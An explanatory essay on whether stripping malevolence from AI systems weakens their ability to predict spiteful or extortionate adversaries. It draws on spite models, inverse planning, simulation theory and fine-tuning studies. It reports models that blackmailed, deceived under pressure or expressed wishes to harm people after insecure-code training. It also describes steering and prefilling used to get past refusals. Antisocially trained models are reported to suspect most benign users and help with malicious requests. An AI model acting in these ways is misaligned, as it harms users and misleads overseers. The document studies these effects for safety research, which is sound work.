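# Whether removing malevolence from AI systems degrades their modeling of malicious adversaries

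## What malevolence, adversary modeling and removal mean

Malevolence is a disposition to value harm to others for its own sake. Developers may want AI systems that lack it, but those systems will still have to deal with people and programs that have it, and with others that do harm for profit. This requires adversary modeling, which means representing a hostile agent's aims, beliefs and options well enough to predict what it will do. Removing malevolence may conflict with preserving this ability. A language model learns what cruelty is and how to be cruel from much the same text, so an intervention against cruel conduct might also damage the model's understanding of cruelty.

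Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a hospital, and a supplier's agent writes that it will cancel every open order unless the hospital pays 15 percent more. Cancelling would cost the supplier $10,000 in lost sales and the hospital $30,000 in emergency purchases. If the supplier only wants money, it has a reason not to cancel, and the hospital can probably bargain. If whoever is behind the message would enjoy watching the hospital struggle, the supplier may cancel even after the hospital pays. The purchasing agent has to judge which motive is behind the threat, preferably without enjoying harm itself.

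### Spite, sadism, vengefulness and extortion

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. They give three examples: generalized spite, aimed at others in general; vengefulness, aimed at agents that seem to have wronged the spiteful agent or broken a norm; and group-specific spite, aimed at members of a particular group. Because the desire can be conditional, an agent that is courteous to everyone until someone wrongs it can still count as spiteful. They note that unconditional spite is rare in humans, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is very common.

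*What is malevolence?*, a long survey of "dark" personality traits, follows the psychological literature in defining sadism as enjoyment of other people's suffering, whether one causes it or merely watches. Sadism is wider than spite because it includes watching, but narrower because it requires a victim who suffers, whereas a spiteful agent may be content with ruining a plan. The survey also treats spite as harm that leaves the person who does it worse off. The Center's definition depends only on motive, so it also counts sabotage that doesn't hurt the saboteur. The survey's definition of malevolence is broader than the one above, since it includes failing to value others' well-being. That would include plain indifference, which is much easier to predict because money alone explains most of what an indifferent supplier does.

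A single number, the spite weight α, captures a fair amount of this:

utility = own payoff − α × the other's payoff

At α = 0, the agent is indifferent to the other side. When α is above zero, it counts the other side's losses as gains. *What is malevolence?* reports a questionnaire item on whether people would take a punch if someone they disliked then received two. That trade is worthwhile only for someone whose α toward that person exceeds one half. Of more than 37,000 respondents, about 21 percent agreed or strongly agreed. They didn't have to take the punch, so this is weak evidence about how many really would. Still, a purchasing agent that assumed α = 0 for everybody could not model such people.

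Extortion, unlike malevolence, is a tactic. The extortionist threatens harm to obtain a concession and need not value the harm itself. A supplier with α = 0 can send the same message the hospital received, and might even carry out the threat at a loss so that the next customer pays promptly. Macé and colleagues similarly call an agent vengeful if it punishes because it wants the offender to suffer, but not if it punishes to deter. Malevolence makes extortion more credible, since carrying out the threat hurts a spiteful agent less. But many extortionists are not malevolent, and a malevolent agent may do harm without demanding anything.

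### Why a developer would want malevolence removed

The hospital's figures show the first reason. To a supplier with α = 0, cancelling the orders is worth −$10,000. To a supplier with α = 0.5, it is worth −10,000 + 0.5 × 30,000 = +$5,000, so that supplier prefers the quarrel. The value becomes positive once α exceeds 1/3. Macé and colleagues make the general point that spite lowers the felt cost of a conflict that destroys resources on both sides, and raises the reward of winning because the loser ends up with less. An AI system with a positive spite weight would therefore be more willing to risk fights that leave everyone poorer. Macé and colleagues add that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict.

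Their other reason is that a spiteful system may treat harm as an end in itself, in which case there may be nothing to offer it in exchange for stopping.

One reason to target the preference and not just the behavior is that agents generally act to protect their preferences, so an early influence on what a system wants might last even if the rest of a developer's alignment work fails. Developers also cannot assume that spite will be absent by default. If training rewards an agent for finishing ahead of others rather than for doing well in absolute terms, the agent can gain reward directly by hurting them. Training on the conduct of people who retaliate when it does them no good could also produce spite. These arguments are conceptual, and Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system.

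Their ideal agent still punishes uncooperative behavior when deterrence requires it, and they acknowledge that others may offer worse deals to an agent that seems less spiteful. They also say that developers need to show that such interventions do not significantly harm competitiveness. A system that misjudged hostile counterparts would clearly fail that test.

### Representing malice, acting it out and valuing it

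In pretraining, developers adjust a large language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. The people in that writing lie, gloat and take revenge, and predicting what they do requires some representation of why they do it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a mild example from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completes a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David, who has been seeking the same job for months, gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know.

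To turn the predictor into a product, developers then post-train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the answers they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is one of many characters the model can write, and that post-training refines that character's traits.

The author comparison distinguishes representing malice, acting it out and valuing it. A novelist who invents a poisoner represents the poisoner's motives and acts the poisoner out on the page, but does not want anybody dead. A model represents malice if its internal state encodes enough about malicious agents to recognize or predict them, and it acts malice out when it produces the words or moves of such an agent. It values malice if harm to others counts in favor of an option when it makes its own choices (α above zero), and only this is malevolence. The hospital's agent needs to represent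 malice and might benefit from acting it out when rehearsing the supplier's next message, but it does not need to value malice.

A model can apparently be trained to act malicious without coming to value harm. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later expressed a wish to harm people, but the same examples did not have this effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether a model might have goals of its own, separate from the Assistant's. If it does, a kind Assistant would be poor evidence of what the whole system values.

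But representing something and valuing it may share machinery. As a model processes text, each layer holds the state of the computation as a vector, a long list of numbers. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and the further a vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) located directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left roughly the direction for that emotion.

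These directions affect the model's behavior. Adding the "hostile" direction while the model read descriptions of activities lowered its preference for them by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. The emotion directions also affected how often the model blackmailed someone. The same directions become active both when a text refers to somebody who feels the emotion and when a situation would provoke it in the character the model is playing. If one direction helps a model both recognize hostility in others and act with hostility, deleting it could weaken both abilities. This sharing of internal structure between concepts is called entanglement, and it is probably the best reason to take seriously the worry that removing malevolence degrades adversary modeling.

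What it means to remove malevolence also depends heavily on how researchers define it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses prompts that define evil as seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering out of malice and hatred, with deception and cruelty as tools. It uses these prompts to elicit plain third-person stories, such as one about a person who responds to betrayal with malicious intent. A direction built from such stories likely mixes sadism with the manipulation and deceit that ordinary extortionists also use. Removing "evil" in this sense would therefore remove much more than spite.

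### Four methods of removal and four possible losses

Data filtering removes chosen text from a model's training data. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Steering adds or removes a direction in the model's internal activity to change its behavior. Character training comes after pretraining and gives the Assistant stable values and manners.

Steering can be quite effective at changing what a model says. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers instructed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to abuse the people a user mentioned, and it scored 19.6 for non-toxicity. Three versions of steering raised the score to between 79 and 85. This result doesn't show what the steered model would predict about an abusive person.

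None of the four methods changes only a model's values, and the side effects can be unexpected. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two models to answer under pressure as they would have without it. Deception nearly vanished, but the models also began to ignore harmless instructions and reveal secrets they had been told to keep. A modified method, which taught the models to recognize the pressure and answer honestly anyway, avoided most of these side effects.

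What, then, might a system lose along with its malevolence? There are at least four possibilities, and they call for different evidence.

*Knowledge loss* means the model no longer has the facts or concepts needed to understand malicious conduct. A purchasing agent whose training data never described extortion might file the supplier's threat as a routine price notice.

*Portrayal loss* means that the model can no longer produce what a malicious agent would say or do. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the tiny share of a model's parameters that contributed most to harmful answers. When they also disabled the model's ability to refuse, it often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Its ability to recognize harmful requests and explain the harm remained largely intact, which suggests that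 a model can lose the ability to portray malice while keeping most of its knowledge about harm.

In *expectation loss*, which is subtler, the model understands malice but assigns it the wrong probability. The hospital's agent may know what a sadist is and still put the chance of a spiteful supplier at 1 percent when the record of past disputes supports 20 percent. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found something similar for human behavior in general. It compared how well models predicted people's choices before and after alignment training, using bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games where players bluff and retaliate. The models without alignment training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The aligned models did better in one-shot games, so the training did not simply make models worse at predicting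 people.

*Willingness loss* means that the model could do the task but refuses or gives a weakened answer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes an example. When prompted to speak as a sadistic persona, Google's Gemma-3-27B declined and wrote about empathy and connection instead. With a small amount of steering, it responded to the same prompt fully in the sadist's voice, so it already had the ability to portray the character.

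Losing the willingness to do a task can look the same as losing the ability. After Orgad and colleagues removed parameters related to harm, models sometimes refused even to explain or detect it, which a hurried evaluator would have scored as inability. When the researchers wrote the first words of the answer for the models, they got past the refusal and found the abilities mostly intact.

### The missing experiment

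A direct test would remove a model's malevolence, confirm that it is gone, and compare how well the model predicts malicious adversaries' next actions before and after the removal. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence is indirect, and each piece differs from the direct test in a different way.

Orgad and colleagues removed the production of harmful answers, but a model can write malware on request without valuing harm, so they removed a behavior rather than malevolence. Tang and Khanna removed deception, which many agents practice without malevolence. Shapira and colleagues measured prediction, but of ordinary people in economic games, and the training they studied changes much besides malevolence. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) is more reassuring. In its experiments, suppressing the internal directions behind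 safety refusals, to imitate a model without safety training, did not improve theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. This suggests that safety training had not been suppressing that ability. General tests of social reasoning can't settle whether the same is true of modeling a counterpart that enjoys doing harm.

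## Predicting a cruel agent from a model of what it wants

A chess player who wants to win can usually predict the moves of an opponent who is playing for a draw. The player has to know what the opponent wants and which moves would achieve it, but doesn't have to want a draw. In principle, a predictor can model a cruel agent in the same way, by estimating the agent's preferences from what the agent does, without drawing on its own. If AI systems work this way, developers could remove malevolence from them without making them worse at modeling adversaries.

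### Working backwards from actions to goals

Inverse planning infers what an agent probably wanted from what it did, the reverse of working out what it should do given what it wants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, compared models of this kind with human judgments. Participants watched an animated dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze containing marked objects, and rated which object it was heading for.

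The modeler begins by listing the goals the agent might have and giving each a prior probability, which is how likely that goal seems before the agent has moved. For every goal, the model then computes how likely each possible action would be. It assumes that the agent is roughly rational, so it usually takes an efficient route but sometimes makes mistakes, and one parameter sets how often. Once the agent has acted, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each goal:

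P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal gains probability if it made the observed actions likely, and loses probability if it made them unlikely. To predict the next action, the model works out what the agent would do under each goal and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable goals:

P(next action | actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions)

People infer an agent's goal from more than the direction in which it is moving. In one maze, a solid wall stood between an alien and two of the objects, A and B. When the alien walked around the wall, participants rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap and the alien still walked around it, they rated B much lower, because an alien that wanted B would have cut through the gap. Inverse planning reproduces this inference without considering what the observer would like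 the alien to do.

### Spite as a number to estimate

A goal can also be an attitude toward another agent. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, put two agents in a maze: a Small one that was trying to reach a flower or a tree, and a Large one that could push it around. A Large agent with a social goal had this reward:

reward = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − cost of Large's own action

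The Large agent helps when ρ is positive and hinders when ρ is negative. A negative ρ is very close to the spite weight α with its sign reversed.

Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each stopped at various points, and judged what the Large agent wanted. The inverse planning model's probabilities for hindering had a correlation of 0.81 with their judgments, compared with 0.66 for a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. In one scenario, the Large agent wandered over both objects and then stepped into the Small agent's path. For both people and the inverse planning model, that step was strong evidence of hindering, but the cue-based model still did not clearly favor hindering over helping eight frames later.

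These figures measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong. Hindering is also broader than malevolence, since a guard paid to block the door would look the same as a malevolent agent in such a maze. But the model did infer a wish to make somebody else worse off without having that wish itself.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives it 6 and you 4, while option B gives it 5 and you 0. By choosing B, it gives up 1 to reduce your payoff by 4. To an agent with spite weight α, A is worth 6 − 4α and B is worth 5, so it prefers B when α is above 0.25.

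Suppose also that the predictor considers only two kinds of agent. It gives a 90 percent prior to an indifferent agent with α = 0 and 10 percent to a spiteful one with α = 0.5. Both kinds pick the option they prefer 90 percent of the time and slip up otherwise. The agent now picks B, which is what a spiteful agent would normally do and an indifferent one would do only by mistake:

- spiteful: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09
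- indifferent: 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09

The probability of spite has now risen from 10 to 50 percent, making the two explanations equally likely. Every further B multiplies the odds of spite by nine, so a second one takes the probability to 90 percent. The predicted chance that the agent's next choice will be B rises from 18 percent to 50 percent after the first B and 82 percent after the second. The predictor's own kindness or cruelty does not affect the calculation.

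The prior matters a great deal, however:

| Times the agent has chosen B | Probability of spite, prior 10% | Prior 1% | Prior 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| 3 | 99% | 88% | 0% |

A predictor that initially estimates the share of spiteful agents at 1 percent does worse in expectation if the true share is 10 percent. The harm is modest over repeated dealings, because the predictor needs only about one extra observation to catch up. But you lose 4 in making that observation, and a single encounter leaves no later round in which to use the corrected estimate.

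A predictor that starts by giving cruelty zero probability can never raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. After ten Bs in a row, it still predicts a 10 percent chance of another. Letting it revise its estimate of how careless the agent is would help somewhat. But even a completely careless indifferent agent picks B only half the time, so the forecast could never exceed 50 percent, while the cruel agent picks B 90 percent of the time.

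### The hypotheses a predictor allows

The damage in that example comes from the predictor's list of possible agents, whatever the predictor's own values are. An experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how much such a list can matter, although it did not involve malice. Participants saw up to four paths by the same alien and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions, every path passed through the same out-of-the-way spot, which suggested that the alien wanted to stop there first. The predictions of a model that allowed for one intermediate stop had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' predictions, compared with −0.03 for a model that allowed only a final destination. The second model always predicted the most direct route and could account for a detour only as carelessness by the alien.

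*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to choices much like A and B. Each simulated agent has one set of numbers that produces its own choices and a separate set that represents its beliefs about another agent's preferences. Watching the other agent changes only the second set, and the argument depends on this separation.

The simulation had 945 pairs, in which one agent chose and the other predicted. The choosers' weight on the other's payoff ranged from +1, where they valued it as much as their own, to −1, where they valued the other's loss as much as their own gain (α = 1). After 24 rounds, the predictors' estimates of this weight correlated with the true values at 0.886. Accuracy was lowest, at about 0.80, when an initially confident predictor faced an erratic chooser. Even the confident predictors initially gave some probability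 to other values, so they could still learn.

Stanley and colleagues then asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer-controlled characters, including a "Competitive" one with a weight of −1. A model that spread its prior over the whole range of preferences fitted people's predictions best, with an error score of 5,811. A version with a frozen prior scored 10,684. Of more than 15,000 models that allowed only a few types of agent and assigned zero probability to everything in between, the best scored about 8,470. These scores measure how closely each model matches people's predictions, so they are weak evidence about which method is most accurate. A model given the true mix of characters from the start, for example, fitted people's answers worst of all.

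The same experiment shows that a cruel agent can look merely selfish when cruelty is profitable. The characters faced eight different trade-offs, and in six of them the Competitive character chose exactly as a purely selfish one did. They differed only when hurting the other person lowered the agent's own payoff, or when the option that raised its payoff also helped the other person. If B gave the agent 7 instead of 5, both kinds of agent would prefer it, so the predictor couldn't tell them apart by seeing them choose B.

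Some motives are impossible to tell apart even when an agent must give up some of its own payoff to act on them. Suppose an agent doesn't care about your suffering but wants to finish ahead of you, and values each point of its lead as much as a point of its own payoff. Its utility is then twice its own payoff minus yours, which ranks every option exactly as α = 0.5 does. A predictor that confuses the two motives will still predict choices well in this game, but may later mispredict someone who hurts people who were never rivals.

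Agents may also harm someone to build a reputation or to deter others. Stanley and colleagues made the other player passive to exclude these motives. Predicting decisions under threat means adding them back, which makes the inference harder, but the predictor still doesn't need to share them.

### Whether a trained network keeps the two apart

This work shows that a predictor can model spite without being spiteful, but not that any language model is built this way. In these planners, a researcher defined a variable for the other agent's preferences, chose its possible values, and kept it separate from everything else. Nobody does that for a language model, so training may or may not produce a predictor that resembles inverse planning.

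A language model might, for instance, resemble the cue-based model, which Ullman and colleagues fitted to scenarios without a movable boulder and then tested on scenarios with one. The cue-based model's correlation with human judgments was only 0.42, and in the reverse test it was 0.36. A language model that had learned to associate malice with insults and open threats could predict familiar villains well but fail to predict a polite one. Its predictions of malicious agents would then be fragile whether or not anyone had changed its values.

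A more serious problem for the separation argument is that a network might predict other agents with the same machinery it uses to make its own choices. Some sharing is plausible, because Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions that apply both to other people and to the model's own character.

Practical limits also make shortcuts likely. Baker and colleagues gave their models the layout of the maze, the penalty for each step and a short list of possible goals. A system that negotiates with a stranger has none of this information and must also estimate the stranger's beliefs. Baker and colleagues note that planning optimally under that kind of uncertainty is computationally intractable, so any real system will have to approximate. One approximation that is always available is for the system to predict that the stranger will do what it would do itself.

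### Predicting others by pretending to be them

According to simulation theory, people predict what someone will do by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making and seeing what decision results. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether people do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces the modern form of the theory to papers that Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published in 1986. Alvin Goldman became an influential defender soon afterwards.

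The main rival to simulation theory is called theory-theory. Its supporters think people predict what others will do using mostly unconscious knowledge about minds, for example that someone who wants a result and believes an act will produce it will tend to perform the act. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an airplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, as in theory-theory, or build a model of the airplane and test it. In simulation theory, your own mind serves as the model.

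The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the process with Frank, who stands outside a café, wants a beer and decides to go in. An observer who is somewhere else and doesn't want a beer can imagine being in Frank's position and reach the same decision in imagination. Simulation theorists say the observer's decision-making runs "off-line" because it doesn't lead the observer to act.

To predict the agent in the earlier example, a kind observer would pretend to gain from your losses, find B more attractive than A on that basis, and conclude that the agent will choose B. This requires decision-making that still works when someone else's loss counts as a gain. So the observer has to be able to generate a malicious choice, but only off-line, which is far from valuing harm. The observer's own α is unchanged when the pretense ends.

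The observer also has to keep their own preferences out of the pretense, which simulation theorists call quarantining. They hold that people start by assuming others are like themselves, and that adjusting for differences takes effort. Gordon distinguishes imagining yourself in another person's situation from imagining being that person. This distinction matters for predicting malice because a kind observer who only imagines themselves in the agent's situation will choose A.

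An example with invented numbers shows how a leaky quarantine could make the prediction fail. Let the kind observer's own α be −0.2, so that each point you receive is worth a fifth of a point to the observer. To simulate the spiteful agent, the observer has to replace −0.2 with 0.5, but suppose it ends up with a weighted average of the two. The simulated agent chooses B only if this average is above 0.25, so the prediction fails once the observer's own α has more than about 36 percent of the weight. For an indifferent observer, with α = 0, the limit is 50 percent. If the observer is as spiteful as the agent, leakage doesn't change the prediction.

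If people or AI systems predict by simulation, their values could affect their predictions even when they know exactly what the other side wants. A kinder predictor would have to do more to keep its own values out of its simulation of a cruel agent. This is probably the most direct way removing malevolence could damage adversary modeling without removing any knowledge, and theory-theory has no obvious counterpart to it.

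The two accounts also differ on the effects of portrayal loss. A system that predicts from theory could lose the ability to speak or choose as a malicious agent and still know what such an agent would do, whereas a system that predicts by simulation would also lose some of its ability to predict. A developer who changes only what the system chooses for itself should preserve its predictions on either account, provided that the quarantine holds. A developer who prevents the system from generating malicious choices even in pretense is relying on theory-theory being correct.

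The risk of that bet depends partly on whether real and pretend decisions come from the same mechanism. Heal raised the possibility of two mechanisms that follow the same logic, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. An intervention could then disable the mechanism for real ones and spare the other. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft think a single mechanism is more likely in humans, because it needs less machinery and because real beliefs clearly influence imagined decisions. The need for less machinery might also favor a single mechanism in a neural network, but that is a guess.

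Daniel Dennett objected that simulating another person is really a way of applying a theory. If he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what came to mind would depend on his knowledge of physics, and he argued that pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be no different. Heal and Goldman answered that a person, unlike a bridge, is similar to whoever is simulating them, so the simulator can use their own decision-making to predict the other person's without any theory of how it works.

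This answer only partly fits a sadist. A sadist presumably gets from wants to plans in much the same way as anyone else, so an observer can reuse their own planning. But the observer has to supply the unusual desire, and will do so only if they know that some people have it and suspect that this person might. An observer who relies on simulation but gives spite a prior of zero will never simulate a spiteful person, and will fail just as the Bayesian predictor did. Losing the knowledge that some people have such desires therefore damages prediction on both accounts.

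Most researchers now accept some mixture of simulation and theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though the evidence doesn't settle how much each contributes. Heal's version uses simulation for the rational steps from beliefs and desires to decisions, and theory for such things as the effects of a drug. By that division, simulation should work reasonably well for predicting a patient saboteur, but predicting a man in a blind rage may require theory.

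Baker and colleagues point out that their inverse planning models are compatible with an observer inverting either a theory of how rational agents plan or their own planning, so the models' success doesn't favor either account. They suggest measuring how observers themselves plan in a given situation and checking whether this predicts how they interpret other people in the same situation. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to change its character and see whether its predictions about others also change.

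## Whether a model's picture of others depends on its own character

Psychologists can't change people's characters to see whether their predictions of others change, but they can compare people whose characters already differ. Philosophers considered much earlier whether character affects how well someone understands others. In Plato's *Republic* (409), Socrates says that having been ill makes someone a better doctor, but having been wicked doesn't make someone a better judge. He says a good judge learns about injustice late in life, as something in other people and not in himself. He also describes a cunning man who has committed many crimes and does well against people like himself, but looks foolish among honest people because he distrusts them without reason. Francis Bacon, who worried more about innocence, thanked Machiavelli in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) for writing about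 what people do instead of what they ought to do, since without a knowledge of evil "virtue lieth open and unfenced".

Plato and Bacon both thought a good person could understand malice without sharing it. Bacon feared ignorance of evil, which in an AI system would be a loss of knowledge. Plato's cunning man errs in a different way, by expecting evil everywhere.

### Cooperators, liars and trusting people

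*Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (Kelley and Stahelski, 1970) drew on experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Kelley and Stahelski inferred that cooperators expect other people to vary, while competitors expect everyone to compete. Their explanation was that cooperative people start competing in self-defense when paired with a competitor, so competitors rarely see anyone cooperate. Competitors might then be right about how people treat competitors but wrong about how they treat everybody else, which would make cooperators better judges of people in general. However, *Role enactment versus typology* (Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart, 1981) noted that earlier tests had left the finding's validity in some doubt.

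Some evidence supports the opposite idea, that it takes a liar to catch a liar. In 2012, Wright, Berry and Bird developed a group game in which people both tell lies and judge whether others are lying. Their *Deceptively simple* (2013) reports that better liars were also better at detecting lies, and that neither general nor emotional intelligence seemed to explain the link. But a person can be skilled at lying without wishing anyone harm. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) used the same game with 75 adults to test whether these abilities were linked to the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. These traits did not make people better at lying or at catching liars. Skill at lying was apparently what helped people detect lies, and that skill resembles portrayal more than malevolence.

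*Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010) found that people who generally trust others were significantly better at detecting lies than people who don't. Participants watched videos of eight simulated job interviews, and in half of them the applicant had been instructed to tell three significant lies. The applicants were MBA students, who were paid $20 and hoped to earn another $20 if a supposed expert believed them, according to UPI's *More trusting, better at detecting liars* (2010). PsyBlog's *Highly Trusting People Better Lie Detectors* (2011) reports that 85 percent of the MBA students whom Carter and Weber asked expected the less trusting people to do better.

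No participant in these studies had to predict what a spiteful person would do next, and a job applicant who exaggerates is a mild adversary. The studies are also correlational, so trusting others may help people detect lies, or being good at detecting lies may make it safer for them to trust. Still, the results don't support the idea that a person needs a bad character to recognize one in others.

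### Four accounts of who uses AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what a language model believed about other people, then measured how it judged and treated them. They call a model's general expectations about its users' intentions its "social prior".

The study began with 1,625 scenarios based on published reports about how people use AI assistants, such as a researcher who wants help surveying a field. Another model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, turned these scenarios into news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents. It wrote each document in four versions that differed only in the users' main motive. In the prosocial version, researchers survey the field to make its findings accessible to others. In the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders and damage rival groups. The other two versions describe users who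 pursue their own goals legitimately and users who just want the task finished.

Each of the four collections had more than 12,000 training documents and about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) 12 copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, three on each collection.

The copies believed what they had read. The original model agreed about 7 percent of the time that users are mainly exploitative, while the antisocial copies agreed 98 percent of the time. Copies trained on different collections still disagreed about users' motives even after a message told them they had been fine-tuned on something false. Kumar and colleagues also found an internal direction that separates true from false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. Each copy's own account of users scored as more true along this direction than the other three accounts.

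This experiment changed a model's beliefs about others and tested whether its conduct changed. A developer who removes malevolence does the reverse, changing the model's conduct at the risk of also changing its beliefs about others. But if beliefs and conduct are linked, this experiment should still show some sign of it.

### Who gets the money

In the trust game, the model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. The model gains money by sending only if more than a third of the tripled amount comes back. In some rounds, the model first saw a record of how the other player had treated previous partners. In others, a random device decided how much to return, and the other player still kept the rest.

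These are the average amounts that the models sent after seeing a record of ten exchanges:

| Who decides the return | Record | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Reciprocal | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Reciprocal | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Reciprocal | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
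| A random device | Exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

Prosocial training can't explain most of the $4.3 that the prosocial models sent to someone who had exploited them, because the original model sent nearly as much to the same person. After only three exploitative exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial models both sent nothing. If kindness had blinded the prosocial models to exploitation, seven more bad exchanges should not have made them more generous.

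The amount a model sends is also a poor measure of what it predicts. Kumar and colleagues asked separately how much the models expected back if they sent the full $10 to an unfamiliar person with no record. The original model expected $11.30 and the antisocial models $9.73. The antisocial models therefore expected a small loss, yet they sent $3.5 on average, compared with $1.5 for the original model. With a reciprocal AI user, the prosocial and antisocial models both expected about $15 back, but the antisocial models sent less than half as much as the prosocial ones. An evaluator who looked only at the amounts sent would overestimate how much their predictions differed.

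Antisocial training doesn't seem to have given the models a general wish for others to lose. Faced with the same exploitative record, the antisocial models sent 8 cents when a person decided the return and $7.19 when a random device did. A spiteful agent, with α above zero, would have held back in both cases, because the other player gains equally from the money either way. The antisocial models seem to have reacted to a person choosing to exploit them rather than to the other player's gain. In a version of the game where no money could be returned, they gave an unfamiliar person about $3.0, although this varied a lot between copies, while the original model gave nothing.

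### Seeing bad intent everywhere

Kumar and colleagues tested the models' reading of intent more directly with 300 tasks. Each task came in a benign version, a malicious version and a "dual-use" version that could serve either purpose. The models judged whether the user's intent was positive, neutral or negative.

The antisocial models attributed negative intent to 78 percent of the benign requests and 99 percent of the dual-use ones, while no other model exceeded 2 percent and 23 percent, respectively. The models differed much less on the malicious requests, where every model attributed negative intent to at least 87 percent.

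If 50 of every 1,000 requests are malicious, an antisocial model that caught all 50 would also flag 741 harmless ones, so only about 6 percent of its warnings would be right. A model with the worst scores among the others would catch 43 or 44 malicious requests and flag 19 harmless ones, so about 70 percent of its warnings would be right. The antisocial model would catch at most seven more malicious requests but treat most honest users as crooks, which is roughly the mistake Socrates attributed to the cunning man.

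The antisocial models also learned little from evidence about a particular user. In another version of the test, the model first saw five earlier requests from the same fictional person. For example, a college instructor asked for a lesson outline with either extra explanations for less prepared students or shortcuts that would give the class an edge over neighboring ones. For dual-use requests, attribution of negative intent was 29 percentage points higher after an exploitative history than after a prosocial one in the prosocial models, 9 points higher in the original model, and no higher in the antisocial models. The antisocial models' rate was already near its ceiling, at 99 percent, but it could have fallen after a prosocial history and did not. These models seem to assume malice regardless of the evidence, which is the opposite error from ruling it out.

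This is fairly good news for anyone who wants a kind model that isn't naive. Although Kumar and colleagues deliberately taught the prosocial models a distorted view of how common good motives are (a form of expectation loss), the models still recognized most malicious requests and gave more weight to a user's bad history than the original model did. But malicious requests often reveal their purpose, which a competent adversary would try to hide. Labeling a request as ill-intentioned is also much easier than predicting what its sender will do next.

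### How beliefs about others changed conduct

The antisocial models recognized malicious requests and helped with them anyway. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full assistance, they averaged 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model, whereas merely distrusting people would have made them more careful. They were less helpful with benign requests, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.87. Their assistance with malicious requests was 0.24 higher when the user had an exploitative history than when the user had a prosocial one.

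The models' answers to personality questions also changed. Machiavellian answers rose from 22 percent in the original model to 96 percent, and psychopathic answers rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. On eight open-ended questions that often bring out misconduct, the average alignment rating fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and each tries to maximize its own long-term income. Every month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely. Before the simulation, Kumar and colleagues gave the Qwen models, including the original, brief extra training to reduce formatting errors.

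| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months of fishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
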